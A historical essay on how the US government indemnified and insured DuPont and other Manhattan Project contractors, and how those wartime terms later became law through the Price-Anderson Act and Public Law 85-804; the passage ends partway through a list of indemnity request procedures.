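Groves was writing years later, but the contract supports him on the main point. The last sentence of the indemnity paragraph in Article XXXII records that the President had used his powers under the First War Powers Act to approve and authorise the government's obligations. He must therefore have done so before November 1943.

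Neither Groves nor the contract explains why the President's approval seemed necessary. The limit in the executive order is a likely reason, because Roosevelt held the section 201 power himself and did not need to rely on his own delegation. DuPont also had a practical reason to want his initials. The contract was secret, the officials who negotiated it would eventually leave, and a claim might arrive decades later. With a copy of the letter in its files, the company could show that the President had approved the promise.

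Roosevelt's initials could make the promise lawful, but under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only when Congress has appropriated it. If a judgment had exceeded the project's funds, the government would have had to ask Congress for more, and DuPont would have had to wait. This was a good reason to set some money aside at the start.

### An insurance policy without a risk to the insurer

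Groves thought the Hanford plant uninsurable because nobody could estimate how likely an accident was, how long its effects would last or how much damage it would do. DuPont did have a large liability policy for the plant from the Travelers Insurance Company, but the way the parties arrived at it shows that Groves was right.

On 5 April 1943 Travelers issued temporary cover on the War Department's standard wartime terms. Under those terms, the premium rose with the cost of claims up to a ceiling, and the insurer bore any cost beyond that. DuPont then said it needed cover of $10 million for injuries and deaths and $500,000 for property damage.

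According to the Manhattan District, these limits were extraordinarily high. A commercial insurer willing to accept them would have had to share the risk with practically the whole casualty insurance industry, which secrecy ruled out. Agreeing on a premium would also have been very hard. The little that the negotiators knew about the plant suggested that an accident could affect Yakima, Walla Walla and Ellensburg, and they considered injuries to people living within 100 to 150 miles of the site.

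At a meeting on 27 May, the negotiators gave up on real insurance and proposed that Travelers draft an agreement under which it could not lose money. The government would advance $10.5 million to DuPont, which would deposit it with Travelers as security. If Travelers drew on the deposit to pay claims, the policy limits would fall by the same amount. Travelers would charge $12,000 a year, recover the cost of claims, and receive a fee for handling each one.

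Travelers signed the agreement in August 1943. It ran from 3 October 1942 until ten years after DuPont's operations ended, and Travelers would hold the deposit for another six months. This agreement is probably the Travelers policy in DuPont's papers at Hagley. Its limits were clearly meant for something much worse than everyday accidents, but the risk stayed with the government. If claims had exceeded $10.5 million, or had arrived after the policy ended, DuPont would have had to rely on Article XXXII alone.

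By 3 October 1945 the policy had produced 174 general liability claims, costing $24,781.88, and 522 motor vehicle claims, costing $29,927.61. Together they came to only about half of one per cent of the deposit.

Insurers on other parts of the project ended up in much the same position. They would not cover secret manufacturing work under the War Department's standard plan when nobody could describe the dangers to them. The District had to offer "modified" plans that removed any possibility of loss for the insurers, who were in effect selling their skill at processing claims. All but one of the insurers on these plans also insisted on a deposit of government money so that a catastrophe would not force them to use their own.

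An insurer normally inspects a factory before setting a price, advises on safety, and investigates accidents. The Army generally allowed none of this on the secret work. It negotiated rates by comparison with war industries known to be dangerous, audited the contractors' payrolls itself, and decided which claims insurers could investigate. In September 1944 Douglas Meigs, a chemist working for another contractor at the Philadelphia Navy Yard, died of steam burns. The Army would not let the insurer, Aetna, examine the cause or visit the scene. It allowed a routine check of Meigs's dependents, then instructed Aetna to pay his widow the sum the state had awarded her.

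### Money for injured workers

Article XXXII protected DuPont, while a separate article of the contract dealt with a benefit fund for the plant's employees. That article begins by admitting that manufacturing would expose employees to serious and unusual hazards from which they could not be adequately protected.

The government's promises started with workers' compensation. Employers in Washington State could not buy workers' compensation insurance from private companies and had to use the state's Department of Labor and Industries. DuPont and the Manhattan District met the department's officials in March 1943, and on the same day the governor signed a law that allowed special arrangements for war projects. The department agreed to handle Hanford claims at cost, using money the federal government advanced through DuPont, and the federal government protected the state against any loss. By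 the end of August 1945, the arrangement had covered 1,868 claims.

This worked for ordinary injuries, but the Manhattan District was more worried about radiation and other unfamiliar hazards, which might disable or kill someone long after he had left the job. It had bought accident and health policies for some scientists and other staff, but those covered them only while they were doing dangerous work. Several major contractors thought this inadequate, and the District Engineer agreed.

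The employees' benefit plan promised up to $10,000, in addition to workers' compensation, to a worker or his dependants if certain hazards caused disability or death. Under its terms at the end of the war, the plan remained open for ten years after the contractor finished its work.

A worker would have had trouble knowing whether he qualified. The hazards the plan covered were listed in a secret letter, which the contract included by reference and the Army's District Engineer kept in his office. The Army also controlled the evidence, and the District Engineer had to decide whether a listed hazard had caused the harm and approve each claim before payment.

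The ten-year limit was a serious weakness, because the District had created the plan knowing that injuries might take many years to appear, as the watch-dial painters' had. Hanford workers whose illnesses appeared in the 1960s would have been too late. The limit may have seemed generous in 1943, when nobody knew how long such diseases took to develop.

Groves also mentions a special fund for claims that did not result from a major catastrophe. He says the government put it under DuPont's control so that it would remain available for many years, and that officials had to approve each claim before DuPont paid it. This is probably the money behind the employees' benefit plan, which DuPont administered. Officials approved the plan's payments beforehand, and the government had advanced the money so that DuPont would not have to use its own. The Travelers deposit fits the description less well,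 because the insurer held it.

The benefit fund at Hanford appears to have been $5 million. Together with the Travelers deposit, that makes about $15.5 million. DuPont's fund is sometimes put at $20 million, which is more than the two combined. The higher figure might include money for DuPont's work at Oak Ridge, but it is safer not to rely on it.

The government closely controlled the money it advanced. Insurers had to keep these deposits in banks or invest them in government securities, and the interest, less expenses, went to the Treasury. The Manhattan District applied the same safeguards to the benefit funds.

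### What Congress and the public could know

Congress knew that the President could approve unusual contracts because it had passed section 201. The section also called for a public record of officials' actions under it, but only when the President considered publication compatible with the public interest. He plainly would not have considered publishing records about the atomic bomb compatible with that interest.

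A member of Congress who read the DuPont contract would not have learned much about the plant. The cover sheet describes the job as the design, construction and operation of a plant to manufacture "a secret product". But the indemnity article was in plain English, and it committed the government to pay for unpredictable hazards without any limit. Very few people were in a position to read it. Even the University of Chicago's subcontractors signed a clause acknowledging that the main contract was secret and that nobody had shown them its terms.

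Under the contract, if a branch or agency of the government opened an inquiry, DuPont could show it the contract, the record of negotiations, and its letters and memoranda about the work. Before the company did so, the Army's contracting officer could warn the head of the investigating body that the inquiry would involve secret matters. The Secretary or Acting Secretary of War could also stop the disclosure by personally signing an order stating that it would harm the war effort or national defence.

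This arrangement gave DuPont, which had been through hostile hearings before, written permission to defend itself with documents that showed how reluctant it had been, and it gave the Army the power to refuse. In wartime the Army's power was stronger, and a congressional committee could probably have seen the indemnity only if the Secretary of War agreed.

One official who answered to Congress, the Comptroller General, knew about part of the arrangement. He headed the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending. He reviewed the safeguards on the insurers' deposits and, according to the Manhattan District, found them reasonable and adequate. His decision is dated 21 October 1943, about two weeks before the DuPont contract. He therefore knew that the Army was placing large sums with insurance companies to protect the insurers from losses. It is unclear whether he saw Article XXXII,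 in which the government accepted a potentially much larger liability.

In 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few House and Senate leaders about the bomb so that they would help get the project's money through Congress. This does not show that they also knew about the promise to DuPont. The other members voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

The public learned the outline of the arrangement in August 1945, when Smyth's official account disclosed that DuPont had asked for the greatest possible protection. The account did not include the indemnity, the list of officers or the President's approval. By then the plant had been making plutonium for months, and the government had been responsible for the consequences since October 1942.

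## Did the other wartime operators get the same terms?

DuPont gave up its profit and received full protection, so its contract alone cannot show whether the government would have protected a company that kept an ordinary fee. Five other operators offer a comparison.

At Oak Ridge, the Carbide and Carbon Chemicals Corporation, part of Union Carbide, operated K-25, which separated uranium-235 by pumping uranium as a gas through porous barriers. Tennessee Eastman, part of Eastman Kodak, operated Y-12, which separated it with magnets. The University of Chicago ran the Met Lab and, until July 1945, the X-10 reactor. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs. General Electric took over Hanford on 1 September 1946.

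### Fees and indemnities side by side

The personnel volume of the Manhattan District's history sorts the project's contracts by how the contractor was paid. Industrial companies generally received their costs plus a fixed fee. Research contractors, most of them universities, received their costs plus overhead, a contribution toward general expenses such as offices and accounting. Overhead is not meant to be profit, but a generous allowance can leave a surplus.

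The type of contract is a poor guide to the size of the fee. DuPont also had a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, and its fee was one dollar. In the table, "unchecked" marks a term that is unconfirmed but may well have been in the contract.

| Operator | Fee | Government's indemnity to the operator | Liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, Hanford | Aerospace Corporation: one dollar | Aerospace Corporation: yes, with no limit on the amount | Manhattan District: no risk to the insurer; $10.5 million deposit |
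| University of Chicago, Met Lab | Manhattan District: probably overhead and no fee, the usual research terms | Aerospace Corporation: yes, the same article as DuPont's | Manhattan District: no risk to the insurer; $3.5 million deposit, shared with X-10 |
| University of California, Los Alamos | Unchecked | Unchecked | Manhattan District: no risk to the insurer; $500,000 deposit |
| Carbide, K-25 | Manhattan District: fixed fee; amount unchecked | Unchecked | Manhattan District: no risk to the insurer; a government guarantee instead of a deposit |
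| Tennessee Eastman, Y-12 | Manhattan District: fixed fee; amount unchecked | Unchecked | Manhattan District: no risk to the insurer; $750,000 deposit |
| General Electric, Hanford | Unchecked | Unchecked | Manhattan District: the same cover and deposit as DuPont's |

Carbide and Tennessee Eastman are the most likely to have earned more than a nominal fee during the war, but whether the government indemnified them remains unconfirmed. The insurance column is complete, but insurance is a narrower protection than indemnity.

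### What the insurance covered

DuPont insured a smaller Manhattan Project job at Childersburg, Alabama, with Travelers on the War Department's standard terms, which capped what the insurer could collect. Claims cost $16,380. With its charges added, Travelers was due $24,637 before tax, just under the cap of $25,720. If claims had cost ten times as much, Travelers would still have collected no more than the cap and would have lost at least $138,000.

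The District removed the ceiling at the secret plants. Aetna, which insured Carbide, could charge the government for every claim it paid and for handling it, as could the insurers of Tennessee Eastman and the two universities. DuPont's special policy at Hanford had the same effect.

DuPont had ordinary insurance at Childersburg and risk-free insurance at Hanford, with the same insurer and the same customer. The difference must come from the work, which at Hanford was secret and unusually dangerous. Columbia University and Linde Air Products, which also worked for the project, stayed on the standard plan.

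The District worked out the first risk-free plan in the autumn of 1943, for Chicago's operation at Oak Ridge, and paid the insurer an extra $5,000 for helping to devise it. Los Alamos had needed cover sooner, so an Army official visited the Royal Indemnity Company in New York on 11 March 1943, and the company issued temporary cover without a limit the next day. Royal had no licence to do business in New Mexico, so a sister company, Globe Indemnity, issued the permanent policies and passed the whole risk back to Royal. The District later cut the fees it paid most of these insurers for handling claims, but not for Los Alamos, because the site was so hard to reach.

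In one 1945 case, the Army left Tennessee Eastman's insurer little to decide. That August, a chemical operator at the company's Oak Ridge plant fell ill and said she had breathed fumes. The Army would not let the insurer investigate and held its own inquiry, which found that escaped toxic gas had put thirteen people from the same department in hospital for a time. The Army then directed the insurer to pay her under Tennessee's compensation law.

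The "indemnifying agreement" mentioned in the records on Carbide protected its insurer, Aetna, against unpaid premiums. Aetna accepted it in place of a cash deposit, and the government would pay Aetna directly if Carbide failed to pay. The term is easy to misread, because the agreement gave Carbide no protection if an injured neighbour sued for more than the policy covered.

That could easily have happened, because the policies had limits. Apart from workers' compensation, where state law set the benefits, the standard plan covered up to $50,000 for one injured person and $100,000 for everyone injured in a single accident. The Manhattan District's list of differences between the risk-free plans and the standard one doesn't include higher limits, so Carbide and Tennessee Eastman probably had the standard limits. DuPont's policy allowed $10 million for injuries and deaths, a hundred times the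 standard limit for a single accident.

Suppose a pipe had burst at K-25 and the gas had injured forty people outside the fence, each of whom won $20,000 from Carbide. The company would have owed $800,000. Aetna would have paid $100,000 and recovered it from the government. Carbide would have had to pay the other $700,000 unless its contract committed the government to covering more. The insurance column therefore can't replace the missing entries on indemnity.

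Chicago's insurer could hold its deposit for ten years after the policy ended, California's for five and Tennessee Eastman's for two. Chicago ran a reactor and handled plutonium, so a long wait for claims made sense. But the insurers negotiated without knowing what the plants did, so these periods are only a rough guide to which dangers worried people most.

### Workers with slow illnesses

The Oak Ridge companies were also more exposed than the universities to the cost of workers' injuries from certain secret hazards. The special benefit plan that paid for these injuries among DuPont's workers also covered staff at Chicago, California, Columbia, Rochester, Harvard and Washington University in St. Louis. The Manhattan District's list of such plans from the end of 1945 does not include Carbide or Tennessee Eastman.

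Officials may have thought that uranium was less likely than plutonium to cause illness years later. If continued exposure made a worker at either of the two uranium plants ill, Tennessee's compensation law gave him nothing and he had to sue. An operator facing such suits had good reason to want an indemnity, even if its plant could not explode.

### General Electric inherits the arrangement

On 19 August 1946 officials met representatives of General Electric and Travelers at Oak Ridge. They agreed to give General Electric, the new operator of Hanford, exactly the liability cover DuPont had had. The government advanced another $10.5 million, which General Electric passed to Travelers. With the new policy in place, Travelers dropped the $12,000 a year it would otherwise have charged on DuPont's policy for ten years after DuPont left.

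General Electric also took DuPont's place in the agreement with Washington State on workers' compensation. It became responsible to the state for injuries to its own workers and for injuries under DuPont that nobody had reported by 1 September. This made it easier for DuPont to leave. It probably cost General Electric little if federal money continued to cover the claims, as it had under DuPont.

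By then the war had been over for a year and the Hanford plant had been running for nearly two years, but neither the Army nor the companies treated it as a risk that a commercial insurer could take on.

### The University of Chicago's contract

The University of Chicago is the only operator besides DuPont whose indemnity a source confirms. The Office of Scientific Research and Development had paid for the Met Lab's early work, but on 29 April 1943 the government and the university signed a new contract under the Army, effective 1 May. Aerospace Corporation reports that this contract included the indemnity article found in DuPont's contract and the article in which the government undertook to keep its promises regardless of other laws on contracts.

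If the indemnity was in the contract from the start, the University of Chicago had a final indemnity clause six months before DuPont did. In April 1943 DuPont was still working under its letter contract. The Army may have developed the wording with both contractors at once, or settled it with the university and then reused it for DuPont.

The two articles may not have matched word for word. DuPont's gives the one-dollar fee as a reason for the protection, which would not have applied to a university working for costs and overhead. The list of officers whose misconduct could cancel the indemnity would probably have needed changes too.

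The University of Chicago needed protection as much as DuPont did. Its scientists supplied the physics for Hanford, and DuPont had disclaimed responsibility for that physics. If a reactor had failed because of an error made in Chicago, the injured could have sued the university for negligence. An indemnity for DuPont alone would not have covered the university in those suits.

The university's medical staff also visited uranium-machining factories, sampled the air, and told managers how to protect their workers. A worker who fell ill after a factory had followed poor advice might have blamed the university.

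The contract that Aerospace Corporation describes covered the Met Lab. Chicago ran the X-10 reactor under a separate contract, and it is unconfirmed whether that one had the same article. It would be odd if the Army had protected the university only for its laboratory.

### The small metal shops

Hanford's reactors ran on short cylinders of uranium called slugs, each sealed in a metal can. Until the site got its own workshops in the summer of 1944, DuPont and Chicago sent much of the metalwork to commercial firms. By July 1946 Chicago had about 200 subcontractors, of which perhaps ten had taken part in the early uranium work. DuPont used about forty suppliers for the slugs, about fourteen of which handled uranium.

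The jobs varied widely. B&T Metals of Columbus, Ohio, pressed 168 tons of uranium into rods. DuPont approached about forty machine shops, and only Baker Brothers of Toledo looked able to turn rods into slugs on the scale required. American Chain & Cable, in Connecticut, is known only to have squeezed eight rods from a diameter of 1.46 inches to 1.39.

Many of these firms knew little about the metal. A surviving one-page DuPont purchase order gives the specifications, price and delivery instructions but calls the uranium "special metal". In April 1943 a representative of the project's Chicago office wrote that one firm would receive no classified information, though "of course, the firm will be working with classified material". He hoped the job would attract as little attention as possible.

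Chicago's subcontracts included an article called "Relation to Prime Contract", in which the subcontracting shop accepted all the terms, conditions and limitations of the university's contract with the government. That contract was secret and the shop had not seen it, so the article added that the shop would not owe money, or be accountable for property or services, beyond what the subcontract required.

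Aerospace Corporation reads this article generously when it treats it as an indemnity for the subcontractors. The article stops the university from holding a shop to a hidden obligation, but it does not promise to pay anyone the shop might injure. An indemnity would also be unusual here, because the terms that one contract imposes on another are usually burdens rather than benefits. Aerospace Corporation was advising a department that wanted to know whether it could clean up these sites, and finding an indemnity strengthened the case that it could.

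A shop's lawyer could still have argued that "all the terms" included the indemnity. The argument had some basis, because the subcontract took effect only after the government's contracting officer approved it, and the government knew far more than the shop about the danger. But the shop would have been claiming under a document it had never read, and would first have had to persuade the Army to produce it.

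The William E. Pratt Manufacturing Company of Joliet, Illinois, shows how the protection worked in practice. It began machining uranium for the University of Chicago in spring 1943. Each day the university sent a day's supply of rod and took back the finished pieces, and a guard and someone from the Met Lab stayed with the metal throughout. In April 1944 Pratt signed a subcontract to grind "short metal rods" at an hourly rate that covered its labour, supplies and use of its machines.

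Under the same subcontract Pratt had to buy workers' compensation insurance at its own expense, with cover for occupational diseases and no limit on the amount. If a grinder developed a lung disease from the dust, Pratt's insurer would have had to pay his benefits. The subcontract did not give that insurer the deposits or guarantees that the government gave to the insurers of the big plants. Royal Indemnity and Aetna had accepted the same risk only after the government removed any chance of a loss.

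DuPont's suppliers had even less written protection. Aerospace Corporation concedes that DuPont's contract only implied it. The article in that contract covers DuPont's losses and does not name its suppliers, so any payment to them would probably have had to go through DuPont.

Suppose uranium dust from Baker Brothers had drifted into the house next door and made the owner ill. If he had sued DuPont for supervising the work badly and won, the government would have paid. If he had sued Baker Brothers and won, the shop would have owed him the money. It could have tried to recover the money from DuPont by arguing that DuPont had concealed the danger. If it had succeeded, the government would have covered DuPont's loss, as it had promised. Otherwise, Baker Brothers would have had to pay the neighbour itself.

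DuPont arranged medical checks for the workers, usually through separate orders to the shops or to local doctors. The checks cost $76 at McKinney Tool in Cleveland and $465 at Carpenter Steel in Pennsylvania. They gave the men some care that a small shop would not have known to provide. The medical records went to DuPont's medical division, so a worker trying to prove an illness, or a shop trying to disprove one, would have had to ask DuPont for the evidence.

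### Was a nominal fee a condition of protection?

Section 201 of the First War Powers Act, the authority for DuPont's indemnity, barred percentage fees but did not require an indemnified contractor to work for nothing. Officials could lawfully have given a company an ordinary fixed fee and an unlimited indemnity in the same contract.

The insurance arrangements suggest that officials did not expect contractors to give up their profit in exchange for protection. The government removed the insurers' risk at K-25 and Y-12, which Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, respectively, ran for fixed fees, and the Manhattan District's insurance history attributes this entirely to secrecy and hazard. That history had little reason to discuss fees, so the omission proves nothing. Still, if the fees were ordinary, both companies received at least this limited protection without giving up their profit.

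Chicago's indemnity fits the same pattern, though a university had no ordinary profit to give up. If Carbide's or Tennessee Eastman's contract turned out to combine a substantial fee with an indemnity article like DuPont's, then operators did not generally have to accept a nominal fee to be indemnified, and DuPont refused a profit it could have kept.

If those contracts had no such article, the result would be harder to interpret. The government might have withheld an indemnity because the companies took a fee, or because a uranium plant, unlike a burning reactor, could not spread radioactive smoke over a hundred miles.

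General Electric would be a better test because it ran the same reactors as DuPont, with the same liability insurance, so a difference in hazard could not explain a difference in terms. If its contract included a normal fee and DuPont's indemnity, then an operator could have both, at least by 1946. If its fee was also nominal, then two successive Hanford operators took no profit, which would make it more plausible that the government expected this in return for protection.

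## How did the wartime terms become standing law for hazardous work?

Of DuPont's two unusual wartime terms, only the indemnity became standing law. Congress authorised it in two statutes, in 1957 and 1958, and the government still gives it to contractors that earn ordinary fees. No law required the nominal fee. After the war, DuPont took on another plant for a one-dollar fee and AT&T ran a weapons laboratory for no fee, but both arrangements had ended by 1993.

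### The one-dollar fee after Hanford

In May 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked DuPont to consider building the commission's next reactors, at Savannah River in South Carolina. DuPont's president was now Crawford Greenewalt, who had watched the first chain reaction in Chicago. According to the Department of Energy, he wanted full responsibility for design, construction and at least the first period of operation. He also wanted a letter from President Truman confirming that the project mattered to national security.

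DuPont again accepted a one-dollar fee and gave up its patents. TIME reported that the terms were the same as at Hanford, but its summary covered only costs, the fee and patents. DuPont probably had its old indemnity too, though the wording may have changed. The fee's origin is clear enough, since DuPont had worked for the same fee only four years earlier.

AT&T is a less certain case. In 1949 the AEC wanted it to run the Sandia Laboratory in Albuquerque, which was turning the atomic bomb into a weapon soldiers could use in the field. The University of California ran Sandia as an offshoot of Los Alamos and wanted to give it up, because its regents thought a university should not make ordnance in peacetime. Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that the company had "an opportunity to render an exceptional service in the national interest".

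Wilson agreed on condition that AT&T took no profit and no fee. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), a history published by the laboratory, explains that AT&T risked the "merchants of death" label that had hurt DuPont. The comparison with DuPont is Furman's, and nothing in the history shows that Wilson copied DuPont's contract. The precedent Furman identifies for the no-fee terms is the AEC's contract with Associated Universities, a group of universities that ran Brookhaven National Laboratory. Sandia's terms therefore look like DuPont's but came at least partly from a research contract.

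Antitrust pressure is easy to document in AT&T's case, though the evidence for it in DuPont's is weak. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, from the rest of the company. Wilson pointed out that the government was trying to break up the same combination it wanted to hire. Sandia Lab News (2019) lists the lawsuit among the concerns he raised with the AEC, along with the fee and AT&T's existing defence work. He wanted the record to show that the government had approached AT&T, and he wanted Truman himself to know about the problem.

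Two senior Justice Department officials told the AEC's lawyers that they saw no antitrust reason to choose someone else. Wilson may have hoped for more, but the suit continued. In a 1956 settlement, AT&T had to accept strict regulation but kept Western Electric.

The AEC tried to pay AT&T a fee. At a meeting on 4 August 1949, General James McCormack, who directed the AEC's military work, argued that a fee would let the agency criticise the operation and "make AT&T pay for blunders". Fred Lack of Western Electric refused. In exchange for taking no fee, he wanted the contract to hold the company to "good industrial practices" instead of a detailed list of allowable costs, and he got something close to that.

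The AEC had submitted its first draft two days before that meeting, and it already contained a fairly broad indemnity, so the agency was offering to protect AT&T while its own negotiator still wanted to pay the company a fee. AT&T gave up the fee in return for more freedom in running the laboratory. This is good evidence that officials did not see working without a fee as a condition of indemnity, though they were not the officials who had dealt with DuPont seven years before.

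Other companies accepted much more than DuPont's $1 fee. Dow Chemical ran Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that shaped plutonium for bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Modification No. 2* (1952) set Dow's fixed fee at $330,000 for the year from July 1952, paid at $27,500 a month. A later text of Dow's contract has a separate article on nuclear hazards indemnity, so by then, if not earlier, a plutonium contractor could have both a substantial fee and government protection.

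DuPont left Savannah River in April 1989. The Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-AC09-96SR18500*, under which a Westinghouse company ran the site from 1996, has a section on "available fee". AT&T gave up Sandia in 1993, and its successor, Martin Marietta, also took a fee.

### Indemnity before there was a statute

After the AEC replaced the Army in 1947, it kept promising indemnity in its contracts. It based the draft Sandia contract largely on one with the manufacturer Bendix, in which the indemnity excluded only "willful misconduct or bad faith".

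Western Electric's lawyers examined the indemnity in the Sandia contract more closely than almost any other part. They worried that the government's promise might be limited to money Congress had already appropriated. Walter Brown, the company's general counsel, thought such a limited indemnity could be "wholly inadequate for the sort of disaster that is possible".

DuPont had escaped this difficulty through the President's war powers. In Sandia's case, the lawyers relied on peacetime law. Congress had authorised the AEC to produce atomic weapons in 1946, knowing that contractors made them. Phillip Wesson, Sandia's corporate secretary, reasoned that the indemnity was merely a necessary part of an arrangement in which the contractor acted for the government at cost. On that view, the AEC's authority to make weapons included the authority to indemnify the contractors who made them.

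The AEC put the question to Lindsay Warren, the Comptroller General and head of the General Accounting Office (GAO). Warren did not object to the government paying for injuries and damage to outsiders even if the contractor had been negligent, and he accepted that no contractor was likely to do the work otherwise. The contract authorised spending of up to $10 million, but he agreed that this limit did not apply to the indemnity. Congress might have to appropriate more money to pay a large claim.

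Warren relied partly on his decision of 19 April 1943 about a secret war contract, whose indemnity Furman describes as "substantially similar". That contract was very probably DuPont's. In GAO's *B-33801* (1943), dated 27 October, Warren answered a letter from General Groves about a proposed cost-plus-fixed-fee contract and mentioned that he had already considered some of its payment terms on 19 April. Groves now wanted to add two provisions, which GAO's *Request for Ruling on Propriety of Contract Modifications* (1943), a summary of the decision, describes as a fund to guarantee insurance premiums and a benefit fund for employees.

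DuPont's contract, dated ten days later, had both. The University of Chicago's Met Lab contract also contained an indemnity, but the university had signed it in April, so it would not still have been proposing it in October. The Manhattan District's history dates the ruling on insurers' deposits to 21 October, which may be a mistake or refer to another letter. If the secret contract was DuPont's, the Comptroller General knew about its indemnity more than six months before the final text.

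This is the clearest documented link between Hanford and a later contract. The wording is also similar: DuPont's contract refers to "unusual and unpredictable hazards" and abnormal conditions, and the Sandia negotiators recognised "unusual, unpredictable and abnormal risks". Sandia's contract also withheld payment only for wilful misconduct or bad faith by controlling corporate officers. In 1988 AT&T was still working under the same contract number and much the same terms.

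The indemnity mattered more to people Sandia might injure than it had to those at risk from Hanford, where DuPont had signed the contract itself and had a large company's assets. Western Electric ran Sandia through a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, which it had set up with $1,000. The subsidiary put the money into savings bonds and owned nothing else. Furman repeats a story that in 1979 staff showed a visiting US marshal a box containing all the corporation's assets, and he could not believe it. Without the government's indemnity, an injured neighbour who won $1 million from Sandia Corporation alone would have collected almost nothing.

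But the promise rested on the Comptroller General's reading of a statute that did not mention indemnity. His office, GAO, has otherwise treated open-ended indemnities as unlawful unless Congress has authorised them, and in an early 1980s decision on civilian contracts it cited rulings to that effect going back to 1928. An AEC contractor in the 1950s therefore had reason to want firmer protection, and a company planning its own power station had no government contract that could include an indemnity.

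### Price-Anderson

The push for a statute came mainly from the planned nuclear power industry. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) minutes on a proposed bill record the assumption that companies would not build and run power reactors with private insurance alone. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held two rounds of hearings on the question, published as *Governmental Indemnity* (1956) and *Governmental Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1957). Westinghouse and General Electric, which built reactors and also worked for the AEC, made it clear that they would not risk their companies on an accident they could not insure against.

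In March 1957 the AEC made public a study estimating that a reactor accident could, at worst, kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers were then offering about $60 million of cover per reactor.

The Price-Anderson Act (*Public Law 85-256*), named after Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson, became law in September 1957. A company with a licence for a large power reactor had to buy all the private insurance it could get, and the government would then indemnify it for up to $500 million more. Unlike DuPont, the company paid for its indemnity, at a rate of $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat, or $7,500 a year for a reactor the size of one at Hanford.

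A separate subsection covered the AEC's own contractors. It allowed the agency to indemnify them for up to $500 million per accident, including legal costs, if their work carried a risk of a substantial nuclear incident. The agency could choose whether to require a contractor to carry some insurance first. Congress expressly allowed the arrangement for both fixed-price contracts and contracts that repaid costs, so it did not expect indemnified companies to work for nothing.

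Several provisions dealt with problems that had troubled the lawyers in 1943 and 1949. The AEC could now make these promises before Congress appropriated any money, and without regard to the Antideficiency Act. It could take charge of a lawsuit against a contractor and settle it. After a serious accident it had to investigate the causes, report to the Joint Committee, and publish its findings unless they were classified.

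Congress also covered companies that the wartime contracts had left out. The machine shops that cut uranium for DuPont, for example, had no clear indemnity of their own. The Act extended the protection to "any other person who may be liable", whether or not that person had signed an agreement with the government, so a supplier whose faulty valve caused an accident at an indemnified plant would have the same protection as the operator.

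In return, victims lost the right to recover damages without limit. DuPont's indemnity and liability had both been unlimited, but the new Act capped them. If a government plant with no private insurance had caused $2 billion of damage, the operator and everyone else responsible would together have owed at most $500 million, or 25 cents for each dollar of loss. A federal court could have divided the money among the victims and held some back for injuries that had not yet appeared.

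The subsection on contractors gave a firm legal basis to what the AEC, and the Army before it, had been promising by contract for years. The law as a whole was not a copy of the Hanford contract, because Congress also had to deal with private power companies, whose position was unlike DuPont's, and the cap was new.

### The contractor provisions since 1957

The original authority to make new agreements ran out in August 1967, and Congress renewed it repeatedly. Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *H.R. 8631*, a White House memorandum on the 1975 renewal, explains that the bill would gradually shift the cost of indemnifying power companies from the government to private sources. The government's contractors kept their public indemnity because they had no electricity customers to pass the cost on to, and the government would have reimbursed most of it anyway.

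The amendments of 1988 changed the contractors' position in several ways:

- The Department of Energy, which had taken over the AEC's plants, now had to indemnify contractors whose work carried a nuclear risk. Before that it had been free to refuse.
- Price-Anderson became the only way for the department to indemnify a contractor against nuclear claims by the public. It could no longer use the war-powers route.
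- The contractors' limit rose from $500 million to about $7 billion, to match what was available for an accident at a power station.
- Courts could no longer award punitive damages against anyone whose bill the government would have to pay.
- The department could fine indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, and their managers and staff could face prosecution for doing so knowingly and wilfully.

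Congress exempted seven operators from the fines, including the Universities of Chicago and California for their laboratories and AT&T for Sandia. AT&T was a profit-making company, but it earned nothing from Sandia, which is presumably why Congress included it with the universities. In 2005 Congress ended the exemption for new contracts but limited a non-profit operator's fines to the fees it received in a year.

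The 2005 law also set the contractors' limit at $10 billion, to be adjusted for inflation at least every five years, and it has since risen past $13 billion. In March 2024 Congress extended the authority to sign new agreements from the end of 2025, the date older guides still give, to 31 December 2065. Congress also raised the limit for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion. General Electric had discussed cover for foreign accidents with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in the early 1960s.

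Officials must now put the nuclear indemnity clause into every management and operating contract that carries nuclear risk, according to a federal regulation reprinted on the website CustomsMobile. The clause, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nuclear hazards indemnity agreement* (2023), normally bars the contractor from buying nuclear liability insurance at public expense. The Army arranged for DuPont to have an insurer that bore no risk, but the current rule includes no such insurer.

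### The war powers become peacetime law

Price-Anderson covers only nuclear accidents. For work with rocket fuel, nerve gas or an untested vaccine, the government indemnifies contractors under a power derived directly from section 201 of the First War Powers Act, which authorized DuPont's indemnity.

Congress revived section 201 for the Korean War and replaced it in August 1958 with Public Law 85-804. Like section 201, the new law lets agencies set aside other contract laws and bans percentage fees, but its purpose is to help "the national defense" instead of the war effort. The law applies only during a national emergency, but the emergency that Truman declared in 1950 was still in force in 1958, and when Congress ended the old emergencies in the 1970s it made an exception for this law.

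In November 1958, President Eisenhower delegated the power to the agencies in Executive Order 10789. Like Roosevelt's order of 1941, it limited them to the money Congress had appropriated, so an unlimited indemnity still needed the President's approval.

President Nixon amended the order in 1971 so that a senior official could approve an unlimited indemnity without going to the White House. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which decides disputes over defence contracts, quotes the condition that this exception applies only to risks "that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear in nature". This is narrower than Article XXXII, which had covered losses from any cause connected with the work.

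*Federal Government Indemnification of Government Contractors* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 1988) divides the procedure into a request, the agency's decision, and any later claim. The steps below follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts, as it stood before a general rewrite began in 2025, so some details may have changed.

1. The company writes to the contracting officer. It defines the risk, explains how the work would expose it to that risk, and lists its insurance, with the limits, deductibles and exclusions.
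2. The contracting officer reviews the request with lawyers and the staff of the programme. An officer who refuses it has to give the company the reasons.
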